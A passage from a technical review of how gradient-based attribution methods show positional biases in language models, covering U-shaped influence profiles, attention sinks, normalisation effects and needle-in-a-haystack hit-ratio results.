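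Herasimchyk and colleagues used no such rotation. Each of their prompts starts at the beginning of a document and ends at an arbitrary cut, so the words themselves could inflate the left end of the profile. This problem is probably small for their ALiBi models, because rollouts computed without any words come close to the measured profiles.

Rotation cannot remove one real effect of position. In ordinary language, a word is usually restricted more by the word just before it than by a word ten places back. A next-word predictor should therefore depend more on recent words, and an accurate attribution should give them higher scores.

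### Ten models at two lengths

Herasimchyk and colleagues measured ten models, five with ALiBi and five with RoPE. For the main measurements, they averaged the profiles across 1,000 educational web texts of 256 tokens each. The profiles were broad and mostly U-shaped, with one peak at the start and another at the end. Both peaks remained with Wikipedia texts of 2,048 tokens. Their prominence varied between models, but no profile showed the collapse onto the first token predicted for attention without residual connections.

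The distances in the previous section also roughly show which end of the prompt has more weight. The Wasserstein distance between a profile and one that puts all its weight on the first token equals the profile's average position, measured from the start as a fraction of the prompt. An even spread has an average position of 0.5. In the RoPE models, the attention-only rollout puts nearly all its weight close to the first token, so its distance from the measured profile approximates that profile's average position. On Wikipedia texts, this distance was 0.62 to 0.65 at 256 tokens and 0.67 to 0.76 at 2,048. The weight therefore leans towards recent tokens, and more strongly in the longer prompts.

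### Profiles layer by layer

Rahimi and colleagues asked how the profile changes from layer to layer. They studied four decoders: GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-2.7B, which learn a separate vector for each position, and Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, which use RoPE. Their score is layer conductance, a version of integrated gradients for the vectors inside the network:

$$C_l(s) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_s^{(l)}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_s^{(l)}}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

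Here $\alpha$ moves the input from all-zero embeddings to the real ones, and $f$ is the logit of the next token. The first factor is how sensitive the logit is to the vector at position $s$ after layer $l$, and the second is how fast that vector changes with $\alpha$. Within a layer, the scores add up to the whole change in the logit, because everything that reaches the output passes through that layer. Rahimi and colleagues divide each score by the sum of the scores in its window and add up the scores of tokens in the same word.

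In the early layers, the last two of the ten positions received 0.3 to 0.4 of the total attribution, compared with 0.2 for an even spread. Their share rose with every layer, and in the final layer the last word received nearly all of the attribution. The share of the first two positions was highest in the early layers and then settled at a lower level. In those early layers it was above 0.25 in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo but lower in Phi-2.

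Low conductance scores at early positions in late layers do not show that those layers disregard early words, because conductance is assigned to positions inside the network rather than to input words. After several layers, the vector at the tenth position also contains information from the first nine words. The model computes its prediction from the last position only, so at the final layer that position receives the whole score, whichever words the prediction depended on.

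The steady rise before the final layer is nearly as unavoidable. The causal mask lets information move only to later positions, so in the simplified network of the previous section the last position's share cannot fall from one layer to the next. In the four-token example with two layers and half residual weight, the last position has 0.391 of the influence at the embeddings, 0.625 after one layer and 1 after two. The first position's share falls from 0.255 to 0.125 and then to 0. Contributions in a trained model can be positive or negative and can cancel, so the model could depart from this pattern, but a rise with depth is the default expectation. The early-layer profiles are the relevant ones for scoring input tokens, and their recency bias is much milder.

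Rahimi and colleagues repeated the measurement on two spoken stories, three encyclopedia articles, three scientific abstracts and a copy of one of the stories with its words shuffled. For every model and layer, the average correlation between profiles from different texts, including the shuffled one, was above 0.99. The profile therefore hardly depends on grammar or subject matter. This doesn't show whether the profile comes from the model or from the attribution method, since both stay the same when the text changes.

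The correlation is also a weak test of agreement at positions other than the last. Suppose two ten-position profiles both have 0.55 at the last position and 0.05 at every other position except the first and fifth. One has 0.07 at the first and 0.03 at the fifth, and the other has these two values swapped. Their correlation is 0.993, although the first position's share is more than twice as large in one profile as in the other. In late layers, where almost all of the total is at the last position, profiles will correlate highly even if they differ at other positions.

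The position effect also differed by word type. Function words such as "the" and "of" had a larger share of their importance at recent positions than content words such as nouns and verbs, which had relatively more at the start of the window. These differences appeared in all four models and disappeared at the final layer. A preposition probably matters most just before the word it introduces, while a noun can stay relevant for longer. A single average profile therefore fits some words better than others.

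A ten-word window has few middle positions. When Rahimi and colleagues widened the window to 50 words on two of the stories, the middle scores dropped further below those at the ends. Recency again rose with depth, and primacy was again weak.

### Recency as nearness to the prediction

In a decoder, the last token is both the end of the text and the place where the model makes its prediction. Masked diffusion language models let researchers separate the two because they learn to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text, and every position can attend to both earlier and later ones. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models with decoders. It paired LLaDA-8B, which was trained from scratch, with the similarly built Llama3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. Dream-7B was initialized from Qwen2.5-7B's weights.

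Each prompt contained 50 solved multiple-choice examples and one unsolved question. Ten examples followed the rule the model had to infer, such as choosing the adjective among three words. The other 40 followed an irrelevant rule about numbers. Piskorz and colleagues shuffled the examples 30 times, which controls for content much as the sliding window does. They computed the gradient norm for the answer's logit.

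All the models had U-shaped profiles when the question was at the end. When Piskorz and colleagues moved the question to the middle of the diffusion models' prompts, the highest scores moved with it, to roughly the 20th to 30th examples. With the question at the start, the first ten examples scored highest and the U shape disappeared. In these models, the apparent recency bias is a preference for text near the token to be predicted. A decoder always predicts at the end, so its profile cannot distinguish this preference from recency bias.

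The high scores at the start are harder to explain. The path-counting explanation depends on a causal mask, but LLaDA has none and did not inherit weights from a model that had one. Something else must raise its early scores, and it may also contribute in decoders.

These early scores also did not match the diffusion models' accuracy. In a separate test, Piskorz and colleagues kept the ten relevant examples together and moved them through the prompt. The accuracy of LLaDA and Dream fell steadily as the block moved away from the question and did not recover at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of the base version of LLaDA-MoE, a related model, hardly depended on the block's position, yet its gradient profile still had peaks at both ends. The two tests arrange the examples differently, so they are not strictly comparable. However, a gradient norm is also high for an early example that could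 disturb the answer without helping the model find it, so a peak at the start is not evidence that the model makes good use of information there.

Piskorz and colleagues describe the diffusion models' profiles as more even than the decoders', but their normalisation limits what this can mean. For each model and task, they subtract the lowest score and divide by the range, so gradient norms of 1.01, 1.00 and 1.02 become 0.5, 0 and 1, as do norms of 51, 1 and 101. The plots therefore show where the middle lies between a model's own extremes, but not how far apart those extremes were.

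### Changing the output

The same model can have more than one positional profile, because a gradient depends on which output is differentiated. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, compared models' next-word predictions with predictions of brain activity from the same text. A linear regression made the brain predictions, mapping the models' internal vectors to scans of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They gave the models contexts of about 640 words and scored each word by applying integrated gradients to the error of each prediction.

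Next-word prediction produced sharp peaks at the start and end of the context, while brain prediction produced a broader preference for recent words. Part of that breadth comes from the set-up, in which readers saw one word every half second and each brain prediction combined the model's vectors for the 16 words shown over four two-second scans. Each of those words is the end of the context for its own vector, which spreads out any peak there. Proietti and colleagues found their main patterns stable when they used only one or two scans, but even one scan covers four words. The comparison still shows that a profile measured for next-word prediction may not apply to another output of the same model.

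The five models also included Mamba, a state-space model, which has no attention and instead passes a running summary of the text from each position to the next. Its next-word profile peaked at both ends, like those of the three transformers. Path counting helps explain this similarity, because it requires only that each layer moves information forward and that residual connections let it stay in place, and both hold for Mamba.

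Embedding models give a more extreme case of dependence on the output. They turn a whole document into one vector, and a search system ranks documents by the similarity between their vectors and the query's. In *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the gradient norm of this similarity for each document token in two models, chosen because their search results had opposite position biases. Qwen3-Embedding-8B did better when the relevant passage came early in the document, and NV-Embed-v2 did better when it came late. They averaged the profiles over 3,131 pairs of an English query and a document of at least 1,024 tokens, with the relevant passage always near the middle.

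For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the scores peaked sharply at the start, fell quickly and jumped again at the last token. This model has a causal mask and represents the document with the vector at the last position, so the jump probably comes from the direct residual path. For NV-Embed-v2, which has no causal mask and pools the vectors of all positions, the scores were low over the first fifth of the document and rose from the midpoint to the end. Each profile was therefore skewed in the same direction as the model's search results. Zeng and colleagues describe this link as correlational, and a comparison of two models chosen for their contrast could hardly show causation.

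The gradient and search biases match better in direction than in size. Zeng and colleagues divided documents into 20 sections and measured how search quality varied with the section containing the relevant passage. For the longest documents, averaged over ten languages, quality in the worst section was 66 per cent of the best for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 19 per cent for NV-Embed-v2. Qwen3-Embedding-8B was thus less biased in search even though its gradients had the more extreme peak, but the gradient profiles covered only English. Both profiles also peaked far from the middle, where every relevant passage was. Across the ten embedding models they tested, Zeng and colleagues found no clear relation between positional bias in search and the use of a causal mask, model size or pooling method. They suspect that training data matters more.

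### Blanking tokens instead of differentiating

Most of these profiles come from gradients, so their shape may reflect the method rather than the model. Herasimchyk and colleagues repeated their 256-token measurement without gradients. They set one embedding at a time to zero, left the positions and the mask unchanged, and recorded the absolute change in the logit of the originally predicted token. They then averaged and normalised these changes as before.

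Across the ten models, the profiles measured with derivatives and by blanking out tokens were close, with a mean Wasserstein distance of 0.06 (range 0.03 to 0.10). The mean corresponds to moving the influence by about 15 positions on average. This is good evidence that the broad average shape is largely a property of the models, because a fault peculiar to derivatives would not appear in almost the same form when tokens are blanked out.

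Two profiles that are 0.06 apart can still differ considerably in detail. For example, a profile with half of its total on the last token is about 0.06 from one that spreads that half evenly over the last 61 tokens and is otherwise identical. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the overall distribution of weight than for the height of any single peak. It also covers only 256 tokens, so it doesn't show whether the two scores stay this close in long prompts.

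The agreement is also between averages, which can match even when the scores differ on every prompt. For example, the password might be at position 50 in half of the prompts and at position 150 in the other half. Blanking tokens gives the password the highest score in every prompt. A faulty gradient score is highest at position 150 when the password is at 50, and at position 50 when the password is at 150. Both average profiles have the same two peaks, even though the gradient score is never highest at the password.

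The ALiBi rollouts don't depend on the text, so they assign the same scores to every prompt of a given length and can't be used to locate a password in a prompt. Yet for the 30-billion-parameter MPT, the rollout was 0.02 from the average gradient profile and 0.04 from the average blank-out profile, while the two measured profiles were 0.03 apart. The rollout thus matched the averages about as well as they matched each other. Similar average profiles are therefore not enough to show that gradients and blanking agree on individual prompts, which would require comparing their token rankings prompt by prompt.

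### Random labels and the plain gradient

The experiment by Kamp and colleagues with randomly labelled strings is evidence that the method matters too. They trained ten copies each of BERT and ModernBERT and counted how often the top-scoring token fell at each position. They measured position bias as the Jensen–Shannon distance, from 0 to 1, between these counts and an even spread. The strings consisted of random periods and commas, a few common tokens ("table", "the" and the period), or 20 different punctuation marks in random order.

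| Position bias, BERT / ModernBERT | Periods and commas | Common tokens | Different punctuation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.39 / 0.24 | 0.44 / 0.05 |
| Input × gradient | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.30 / 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients, not multiplied by input | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.23 / 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients, multiplied by input | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.17 / 0.11 | 0.31 / 0.09 |
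| LIME | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.24 / 0.03 |
| SHAP | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.23 / 0.10 |

On periods and commas, the plain gradient was clearly the most biased method for both models. In ModernBERT, it very often ranked the first token highest. Integrated gradients without the multiplication by the input were far more even, scoring 0.11 and 0.16. The standard version, which includes the multiplication, scored 0.31 and 0.34, much less even than the variant without it but still clearly below the plain gradient. LIME, which removes words and fits a linear surrogate model to the resulting outputs, scored 0.23 and 0.07.

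A method that picked tokens at random would have a bias close to zero, so a low bias does not prove that a method is accurate. Counting only the top token can also turn a small preference into a large bias. If the first token's gradient were always one per cent larger than the others, the first token would always rank top, and the bias would be near its maximum.

The model also contributed to the bias. On different punctuation marks, the plain gradient's bias was 0.44 in BERT but 0.05 in ModernBERT. The preferred positions also changed between copies of the same model that differed only in their random seed, by more than chance would explain, which would not happen if the preference came from the method alone.

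Kamp and colleagues also checked whether two common faithfulness tests would reveal the plain gradient's positional bias. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the correct label's probability after removing the top-scoring token. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only that token. On the strings of different punctuation marks, both scores were close to zero for all six methods, so neither test distinguished the plain gradient from the others. They conclude that these tests cannot detect positional bias in a model that has failed to learn its task.

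The tests could not have worked with random labels anyway. Suppose removing the first token always raises the probability of class 1 by 0.1. The probability of the assigned label then rises by 0.1 for the half of the strings labelled class 1 and falls by 0.1 for the other half, so the average change is zero. The tests would therefore give the same result whether a classifier ignored the first token or relied on it heavily. Recording the absolute change in the output when each position is blanked, as Herasimchyk and colleagues did, would help distinguish these cases.

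In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues trained the same two models to recognise statements about cause and effect, reaching F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) above 0.98. Each input had three sentences, presented in all six orders, so an unbiased method should place its top token in the first, second and third sentence equally often. After this training, the plain gradient was no longer the outlier. On inputs with causal statements, the most biased method was integrated gradients for BERT and SHAP (with a bias of 0.11) for ModernBERT. The method with the strongest positional bias therefore depends on the model and the task. Neither experiment covered long inputs.

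## The first token and attention sinks

The peak at the start of a positional profile often falls on a token with no meaning of its own, such as the BOS token that many models put at the start of every prompt. Path counting gives any first token some extra influence, but trained models also attend to it heavily within individual layers. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) called such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They trained two 160-million-parameter models, one with a dedicated sink token at the start of every sample. That model directed its surplus attention to the sink token across layers and heads. To process long streams of text, it needed to keep only this initial token in memory, while the ordinary model needed to keep several.

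### How a head does almost nothing

A sink lets a head do almost nothing, even though the head's attention weights must add up to one. The head can put most of its weight on a token whose value vector is nearly zero. Its output is then also nearly zero, so the residual connection carries the position's vector forward almost unchanged.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the BOS token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the BOS token the shortest, so the head changes a token's vector substantially after an apostrophe and hardly at all elsewhere.

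Barbero and colleagues found that average attention to the BOS token exceeds 0.8 in 46 per cent of heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 73 per cent in the 70-billion version and 78 per cent in the 405-billion version. In *The Singular Anchor*, Khalil compared GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models on five kinds of text. The first token was the dominant sink in all three families, most strongly for short texts and least strongly for code.

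Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested whether sinks form because attention weights must sum to one. They replaced the softmax with a sigmoid that computes each weight separately, which removed this constraint. No sinks formed in models of up to one billion parameters. Gu and colleagues conclude that the softmax is at least part of the cause.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also keep a deep model from mixing its tokens' vectors until they become too similar. In Gemma 7B, they changed one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to other positions. The change spread much further when they removed the BOS token. A sink can therefore lower the gradient scores of ordinary tokens as well as raise its own, because a head that gives 0.9 of its attention to BOS passes on little of any change in the other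 tokens.

Sinks usually occur with massive activations, a few entries in a token's internal vector that are far larger than the rest. In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token had a much longer internal vector than other tokens but much shorter keys and values. Its key attracts attention because it points in a similar direction to most queries, which makes the dot products large even though the key is short. Most current models normalise each vector before the attention block, so a massive activation affects attention through the vector's direction rather than its length. It dominates the normalised vector and keeps its direction nearly constant, so the model can learn weights that turn that direction into a key that attracts attention and a small value.

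### Whether sinks are present before training

Chowdhury's geometric account, described earlier, predicts that influence peaks at the first tokens in an untrained network. Gu and colleagues found that sinks emerge only after a model has trained effectively on enough data, and that they are weaker with small learning rates. These findings are compatible because a token's influence across all layers is different from the attention it receives in one layer. In an untrained network with nearly uniform attention, the last of 2,048 tokens gives the first token about 1/2,048 of its attention. The first token's extra influence comes from the larger number of paths that connect it to the output through the layers, which doesn't require a sink in any single layer.

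Barbero and colleagues' training runs are also evidence against the idea that geometry forces sinks to form. Their models of about 120 million parameters had no sinks at the start of training. Sinks then developed more strongly in models trained on longer contexts, and hardly at all in a model trained on contexts of 128 tokens. In other runs, the researchers always put a BOS token first during training. At a threshold of 0.3, 91 per cent of heads in the trained model had a sink on the BOS token, but without that token almost no heads had a sink on the first word. The causal mask was the same in both cases, so being first was not enough to make a token a sink.

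*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) found that changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink. This also suggests that training causes the sink, but the models had only about a million parameters, so it is weak evidence about large ones. The architecture probably helps determine where the sink forms, because under a causal mask the first token is the only one that every position can attend to, which makes it a convenient place for surplus attention.

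### What a gradient measures at a sink

Let $s_j$ be the attention score of token $j$ before the softmax, and let $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$ be the head's output. Raising $s_j$ increases the weight $a_j$ and reduces all the other weights:

$$\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial s_j} = a_k(\delta_{kj} - a_j),$$

where $\delta_{kj}$ is one if $k = j$ and zero otherwise. The derivative of the output is therefore

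$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = \sum_k a_k(\delta_{kj} - a_j)\, v_k = a_j v_j - a_j o = a_j (v_j - o).$$

A token's attention score affects the head's output when the token has a substantial attention weight and its value differs from that output. A sink meets both conditions whenever the head's output is nonzero, even if the sink's value is zero.

Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, and their values are single numbers. The sink has weight 0.9 and value 0, and a content token has weight 0.1 and value 1, so the output is 0.1. The derivative of the output with respect to the sink's score is $0.9 \times (0 - 0.1) = -0.09$, and the derivative with respect to the content token's score is $0.1 \times (1 - 0.1) = +0.09$.

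| Two-token head, output 0.1 | Sink | Content token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value | 0 | 1 |
| Contribution to the output (weight × value) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Derivative with respect to attention score | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| Derivative with respect to value | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Drop in output when the token is removed | −0.9 | 0.1 |

The sink's −0.09 correctly reflects that a little more attention to the sink would reduce the head's output. But the sink affects only the size of that output and supplies none of its content. The gradient norm also discards the sign, so the sink and the content token look equally important on this pathway.

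With more content tokens, the sink can look more important than any one of them. The derivatives for all the scores always add up to zero, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. If ten content tokens with value 1 share the remaining weight of 0.1, each has a derivative of 0.009, while the sink's is still −0.09, as large in magnitude as all ten combined.

The derivative of the output with respect to a token's value is the token's attention weight, so the gradient norm is nine times as large for the sink as for the content token, even though the sink contributes nothing to the output. Multiplying each derivative by the value gives 0 for the sink and 0.1 for the content token, which is the correct division of the output. Input × gradient does not fully share this advantage, because it multiplies by the token's embedding, which may not be small when the value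 is.

A head that is almost completely off is saturated in the sense described earlier. With a sink weight of 0.999, the score derivatives are about 0.001 in size, but the derivative with respect to the sink's value is 0.999. The sink therefore gets most of its score-pathway gradient from heads that are partly on, since heads that are off contribute mainly through the sink's value.

Ablation also overstates the sink. Removing the sink makes the softmax put all the attention on the content token, which raises the output from 0.1 to 1. Removing the content token lowers the output only from 0.1 to 0. Ablation therefore gives the sink an absolute score nine times that of the only token with content. In a full model, removing the sink can disrupt every prediction. When Barbero and colleagues removed the BOS token from a model that had always seen it first in training, the average loss rose from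 2.69 to 7.56, which corresponds to about a 130-fold fall in the typical probability of the correct next token.

In a decoder, the first position attends only to itself, so a BOS token there has the same vector at each layer regardless of the rest of the prompt. A gradient with respect to its embedding measures the effect of slightly changing that embedding, but the embedding never differs between prompts. When the model uses no BOS token and an ordinary word comes first, that word's score can reflect both its meaning and its role as a sink.

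### The effect of normalisation

So far, the calculation leaves out the normalisation before each attention block. A common form, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies the result by learned factors $\gamma$:

$$y = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}.$$

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, show that this step multiplies the size of the gradient passing back through it by at most $\max|\gamma| / \mathrm{rms}(x)$. If a token's vector is 100 times larger, this limit is 100 times lower. Massive activations therefore reduce the gradient at the same tokens where attention sinks increase it.

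Chen and colleagues measured both effects in two models they trained and four pretrained ones, including Llama-3.1-8B. Just after normalisation, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Backpropagating through the normalisation step then reduced the gradient most where the activation was largest. In the models they trained, the attention block usually changed the size of the residual stream's gradient only slightly. The damping from normalisation therefore offsets most of the sink's effect within a layer, but small changes can add up over many layers. An increase of 5 per cent per layer would make the gradient nearly five times as large over 32 layers.

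The first token's attribution score depends on how its activation became large, not only on its size, because normalisation affects the gradient at the original embedding differently in each case. If a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector 1,000 times as long as the existing one, the existing vector makes up only about a thousandth of the normalised result, and its gradient shrinks accordingly. If the block instead multiplies the existing vector by 1,000, normalisation reverses the multiplication and the gradient is unchanged.

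Measurements at the embeddings suggest that the two effects partly offset each other. Herasimchyk and colleagues' influence profiles peaked visibly at the first tokens, but influence was not concentrated almost entirely there. These averaged profiles do not isolate the effect of sinks, because the number of paths from early tokens also contributes to the peak.

### Gradient sinks in training

Chen and colleagues call the concentration they measured a gradient sink. It differs from an attribution score because they measured gradients of the training loss, which covers predictions throughout the text, while an attribution of "Yin" uses the gradient of a single output at the end of one prompt.

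For one head, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the value at position $s$ is

$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for position $t$. If 2,047 later tokens each give a sink 0.9 of their attention, the attention weights in this sum add up to about 1,842. For an attribution taken at the last position, the sum in the final layer has only one term, with a weight of 0.9. Earlier layers have more terms because information from many positions can still reach the last one, but the concentration will generally be different.

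Chen and colleagues also sum the gradients over a batch, as an optimiser would, before taking their lengths. This favours positions where the gradients point in similar directions across texts, because gradients in different directions partly cancel. Their ratio of 10 to 100 therefore doesn't mean the first token would score 10 to 100 times as high in a saliency map of the Hagazin prompt.

To test whether this training pressure leads to massive activations, they used a modification called V-scale, which multiplies each value vector $v$ by $\lVert v \rVert^2 / (\lVert v \rVert^2 + C)$, where $C$ is a learned positive number. Long vectors stay almost unchanged, while short ones, such as those at sinks, shrink and pass back much less gradient. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale reduced the median gradient ratio from about 40 to 5.6. Massive activations shrank considerably, but the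 attention sinks remained. Changing only the backward pass had a similar effect. This is good evidence that massive activations develop partly in response to concentrated gradients during training.

### BOS scores in practice

*ADAG* provides more direct evidence about attribution. In this 2026 study, Arora, Wu and colleagues built a system that traces and describes the internal computations behind a model's answers. To learn which input tokens activate a neuron, they scored each token with a form of input × gradient, using the neuron's activation as the output. They sampled 128 feed-forward neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and scored the texts that activated each neuron most strongly. Each text was up to 128 tokens long.

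Most of the attribution in the later layers went to the BOS token. Arora and colleagues suggest that attention sinks cause this, since neurons in these layers depend on attention for information from distant tokens. They exclude BOS from all their input attributions. Without BOS, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

These scores come from RelP, a form of LRP that modifies the backward pass and sends no gradient through queries and keys. The volume-control derivative $a_j(v_j - o)$ therefore doesn't affect them, and BOS's share must come from elsewhere. A small value can still contribute a lot when its weight is large. If the sink in the two-token example had a value of 0.2 instead of 0, it would contribute 0.18, compared with 0.1 from the content token. Since the BOS value is the same in every prompt, this contribution acts like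 a fixed bias scaled by the attention weight.

RelP also makes the scores at each layer add up to the output. Damping the gradient at a massive activation doesn't simply reduce the token's share, because RelP multiplies the reduced gradient by the large activation. We therefore can't infer from the *ADAG* result how much an ordinary gradient norm would assign to BOS. The result is also about individual neurons rather than the model's answer.

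Leaving BOS out of a map removes only its own score, but the attention BOS receives can also affect other tokens. In *Uncovering the Role of Initial Saliency in U-Shaped Attention Bias*, Qiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) weakened the attention that tokens in the first two of ten documents gave to the first token. Those documents then received less attention when the model predicted its answer. Strengthening the same attention for middle documents increased the attention they received. These results show that the first token can change how a model attends to the rest of the prompt, though they concern attention weights rather than gradients.

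### Integrated gradients near a zero baseline

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu and colleagues found a related problem with integrated gradients. One prompt led the model to describe a person as "liberal", and the gradient norm identified "Columbia" as the most influential token. Integrated gradients instead gave very high scores to tokens near the start, which obscured "Columbia".

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues examined the gradients at individual points on the path from all-zero embeddings to the real prompt. At 1 per cent of the way along, the gradients were large and fell roughly exponentially from the first token onwards. Further along, function words such as "and" often scored highest. The scores approached the ordinary gradient norm only near the end of the path. The large gradients near the start of the path dominated the total, and Liu and colleagues attribute the concentration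 of these gradients on the first tokens to attention sinks.

Attention sinks are a plausible cause, but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Near the zero baseline, the embeddings are almost identical, so attention may be close to uniform. In that case, path counting alone predicts high scores for early tokens. Normalisation could explain the size of the gradients, because dividing by the length of a very short vector amplifies them. Liu and colleagues did not test these possibilities separately.

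Their accuracy tests also suggest that the problem depends on the model. They set the 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with the highest attributions to zero and combined the resulting drops in the correct word's log-probability into one score, where more negative is better. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on stories that require distant context, integrated gradients scored −0.67 and the plain gradient norm −1.16. For Qwen2.5 of the same size, the scores were −1.39 and −1.34. Chen and colleagues found strong first-token gradients in Qwen2.5 too, in its 7-billion-parameter version, so a sink alone may not be enough to make integrated gradients fail.

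Liu and colleagues also report that early tokens scored higher than expected with a gradient that is not integrated along a path. They measured how each token affected the length of the final internal vector, which controls the model's confidence, as the model continued a random series of numbers. They again attribute the high scores to attention sinks without testing this separately.

### Delimiters and punctuation

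Attention sinks are not always at the first position. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that found them on words with little meaning, at no fixed position. The BOS token can also act as a sink in the middle of a text. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped the BOS token with the 16th token. Sinks formed both at BOS in its new position and on the ordinary token that was now first. In Llama-2-7B, the sink measure for the first position fell only from 0.93 to 0.92.

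Punctuation marks, line breaks and chat turn markers are plausible sinks of this kind because they are frequent and carry little content. A map of the Hagazin prompt could therefore have high scores on full stops in the essay even with the BOS score removed. The spikes that Chowdhury measured at document boundaries may be related, but Chowdhury did not check whether the boundary tokens were attention sinks.

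A delimiter is harder to interpret than BOS because it can attend to the text before it. The full stop after the password sentence could carry information about "Yin" to the final position. If a massive activation dominates the full stop's vector, little of that information is likely to survive normalisation, and the token is probably acting mainly as a sink. Without a massive activation, a high score could reflect real content. The attribution score alone cannot distinguish these cases, but the size of the token's internal vector and its value vector can help.

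### Models with weaker sinks

Several changes to attention make sinks unnecessary. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Miller's 2023 proposal to add a constant to the softmax denominator, which lets all of a head's weights approach zero. In the two-token example, this constant could replace the sink and leave the content token's weight at 0.1. The content token's score derivative would still be +0.09, but no input token would receive the matching −0.09.

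Gated attention, introduced in 2025, multiplies an attention head's output by a number that the model computes from the current input. Rizwan and colleagues cite results by Qiu and colleagues for a 15-billion-parameter model, in which the gate reduced average attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent and the mean largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. A gate shared between heads also reduced the activations but left 30.1 per cent of attention on the first token. Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the gate's effect in their own million-parameter models, so the effect may depend on scale.

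Kimi K3, a 2026 model, uses softmax attention with this gate in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 layers pass a fixed-size summary along the text instead. Rizwan and colleagues note that the model's technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of attention sinks.

The results on gated attention that Rizwan and colleagues cite cover attention weights and activation sizes, not attribution scores, so they don't show how gating affects a saliency map. In the two-token example, a gate of 0.1 would let the head give all its attention to the content token and still produce an output of 0.1. The size of the output would then depend on the gate, which the model computes at the position where the head writes its output. At the end of the Hagazin prompt, that position is the final colon. Gating could therefore lower the first token's gradient score and raise the last token's, replacing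 some primacy bias with recency bias.

*BOS Summary* (2026) instead gives the BOS token information about the current prompt. Attention to BOS fell in all five combinations of model and input type, and attention to the prompt rose. The BOS token's attribution score would be harder to dismiss in such a model, because the token contains information that could affect the answer.

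## What happens to gradient scores as the prompt grows

Most of the positional profiles above come from prompts of 256 to 2,048 tokens. In longer prompts, only a very small share of the gradient score falls on the relevant tokens. This is partly because every irrelevant token has some score, and a longer prompt contains more irrelevant tokens. The relevant tokens may also stand out less from the irrelevant ones, which would be a more serious failure of the method.

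### The needle-in-a-haystack stress test

Zhang and colleagues built a stress test from prompts like the Hagazin example. They placed the password sentence at depths from 10 to 90 per cent and varied the amount of filler around it. They tested LLaMA-2-7B on prompts of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. For Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the prompts ran to 10,000 tokens. For each attribution method, they scaled the scores to sum to one and calculated the hit ratio:

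$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{score on system prompt, password sentence and question}}{\text{total score}}.$$

Their uniform baseline gives every token the same score, so its hit ratio is the relevant tokens' share of the prompt. For Mistral-7B at 1,000 tokens, this is 7.20 per cent, so 72 tokens count as relevant. The table compares this baseline with the two gradient scores. The $r$ columns, calculated from the published percentages, show the average relevant token's score divided by the average filler token's score.

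| Model and prompt length | Uniform (%) | Gradient norm (%) | $r$ | Input × gradient (%) | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 1,000 | 7.20 | 10.22 | 1.5 | 13.58 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B, 3,000 | 2.40 | 3.23 | 1.4 | 3.31 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B, 5,000 | 1.44 | 2.41 | 1.7 | 2.28 | 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B, 10,000 | 0.72 | 1.17 | 1.6 | 1.81 | 2.5 |
| Qwen-14B, 1,000 | 8.20 | 9.35 | 1.2 | 10.27 | 1.3 |
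| Qwen-14B, 3,000 | 2.73 | 2.91 | 1.1 | 2.96 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-14B, 5,000 | 1.64 | 2.32 | 1.4 | 2.56 | 1.6 |
| Qwen-14B, 10,000 | 0.82 | 1.43 | 1.8 | 1.45 | 1.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 1,000 | 7.50 | 11.49 | 1.6 | 12.20 | 1.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 2,000 | 3.75 | 8.21 | 2.3 | 4.44 | 1.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 3,000 | 2.50 | 4.44 | 1.8 | 3.49 | 1.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 4,000 | 1.88 | 2.28 | 1.2 | 1.68 | 0.9 |

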